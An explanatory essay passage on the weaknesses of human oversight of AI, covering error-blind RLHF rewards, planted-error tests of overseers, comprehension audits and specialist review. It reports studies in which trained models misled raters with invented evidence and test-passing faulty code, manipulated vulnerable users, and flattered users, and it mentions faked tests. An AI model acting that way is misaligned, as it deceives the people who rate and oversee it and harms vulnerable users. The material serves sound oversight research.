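In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a checker's mistakes affect the model itself. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Human raters choose the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices.
4. They adjust the first model so that it writes answers the reward model scores highly.

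Whether an answer is true affects this process only through the raters' choices in the second step. If raters can't see an error, training doesn't penalize the model for making it.

A simplified version, in which a rater approves or rejects each answer, shows what the model gains by being right. The share of answers that the rater approves is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − h)

where e is again the share of wrong answers, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval by h − f. With a perfect rater this is 1. With a rater who has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%, it is only 0.2, so the reward for being right is a fifth as large. If the two rates are equal, the model gains nothing by being right.

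A model's approval rate can also rise because its errors become harder to see. Suppose raters wrongly reject 10% of right answers. One version of a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and raters catch 60% of those errors, so they approve 80% of its answers. Another version gets 25% wrong, but raters catch only 10% of those errors, so they approve 90%. Training would favour the second version even though it makes more mistakes.

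Wen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with a standard form of RLHF on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, some learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and others wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people had devised. Raters with more time might have caught more errors, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

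A related failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, because the update had made the model flatter users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

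Such behaviour can be hard to find by sampling. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A person reading 20 random conversations would have only a one-in-three chance of seeing one with a vulnerable user. Vulnerable users may be harder to identify among real people, but a high average approval rating can't rule out this kind of manipulation.

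Developers can avoid human raters by having a program mark the work, such as a set of tests for code, but then the tests themselves need checking. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete work and faked tests among the misbehaviour that other researchers have documented. Debate, a scalable oversight method, would instead reward a second model for exposing the first one's errors. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production.

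### Testing the checker with planted errors

An institution can measure how many errors its overseers catch instead of assuming that they are competent. A specialist adds errors to some reports, and the overseers review those reports as usual. The specialist then counts how many of the added errors they caught and removes any they missed before anyone acts on the reports. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

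Suppose an overseer catches 6 of 20 planted errors. The hit rate is 30%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 54%, a range wide enough that its two ends could justify different decisions. If one report in ten is wrong and the false alarm rate is 10%, a check with a 54% hit rate is worthwhile if accepting a wrong report does at least about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With a 12% hit rate, accepting a wrong report would have to do at least 7.5 times as much harm. Had the overseer caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the interval would have been roughly 21% to 40%, a much more useful range. A council that reads few AI-assisted reports would probably have to set aside a few days for a test or share one with other councils.

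The choice of planted errors matters as much as their number. If most of them are invented citations, which are the easiest to plant, an overseer who learns to look up citations can score well without noticing a double count or a missing comparison. Planting five errors of each of the four kinds gives too few of each to measure the overseer's hit rate for that kind precisely. An overseer who misses all five omissions could still have a true hit rate for omissions as high as 52%.

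The test also needs to include sound reports, to measure the false alarm rate. People who expect planted errors will probably look harder than usual, so a one-off test would overstate how well they normally catch errors. But the same effect is a reason to keep planting errors permanently, since people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

AI developers could do something similar. Bodkin and colleagues describe oversight red-teaming, a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether the company's oversight detects the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mostly tests automated oversight rather than human overseers.

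### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing people more directly through comprehension audits, in which outside auditors question an AI developer's staff to find out whether they understand work that AI helped them produce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

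Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to public AI software from 224 organisations to see whether people outside these companies were also reviewing less. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, so they apparently wrote less about each one. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers paid less attention, but doesn't prove it.

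Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, which might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its decisions. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the industry can.

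The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff have closed the gap in their understanding. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

A fairly small number of random audits would reveal widespread ignorance. If staff would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

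Bodkin and colleagues describe several ways the audits could go wrong. Staff might cram, which is why the notice is short. Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Individuals might become scapegoats, so the proposal forbids using the results against them. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check their work more carefully if they may have to explain it, but the evidence on accountability is mixed. Nobody has tried the audits yet, and the first step would be a pilot without binding consequences.

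The method suits people who ought to understand the work, so it would have been more useful for testing the staff who wrote the Tromsø plan than the councillors who received it. An author who had never opened a cited study would have had trouble explaining, without a chatbot, what it found and where they had read it. A confident author might still bluff a lay questioner. The proposal requires auditors with a subject expert's technical knowledge, so it relies on specialists as well as testing them.

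### Sending cases to specialists and making checks cheaper

A weak overseer is more useful for choosing what a specialist should look at than for giving the final verdict. Out of 100 reports, ten of them wrong, the overseer in the opening example would reject three wrong ones and nine good ones. If a specialist then checks those 12, the nine good reports take some of the specialist's time but are not discarded. A random 12 would include only 1.2 wrong reports on average.

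The other seven wrong reports never reach the specialist, so an institution shouldn't rely on the overseer's doubts alone. It could also send the specialist every decision that would be hard to reverse and a random sample of the rest. Some errors are invisible in any single case, so Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check outputs as they appear from people who look for patterns across many of them. Catching Horizon's false shortfalls required the second kind of overseer, because each one looked like theft on its own.

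Lawmakers and institutions can also require outputs that are easy to check, such as reports that include copies of their sources. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret an output correctly, but it doesn't require every output to include the evidence for it.

The same change would improve training. If attached sources raise a rater's hit rate from 30% to 80% while the false alarm rate stays at 10%, the reward for being right rises from 0.2 to 0.7. But if raters reward answers just for having a source, a model may learn to supply impressive ones, as Wen's models did when they invented evidence. A program should confirm that each quotation appears in the source before a rater or councillor sees it, though someone still has to judge whether the source supports the conclusion.
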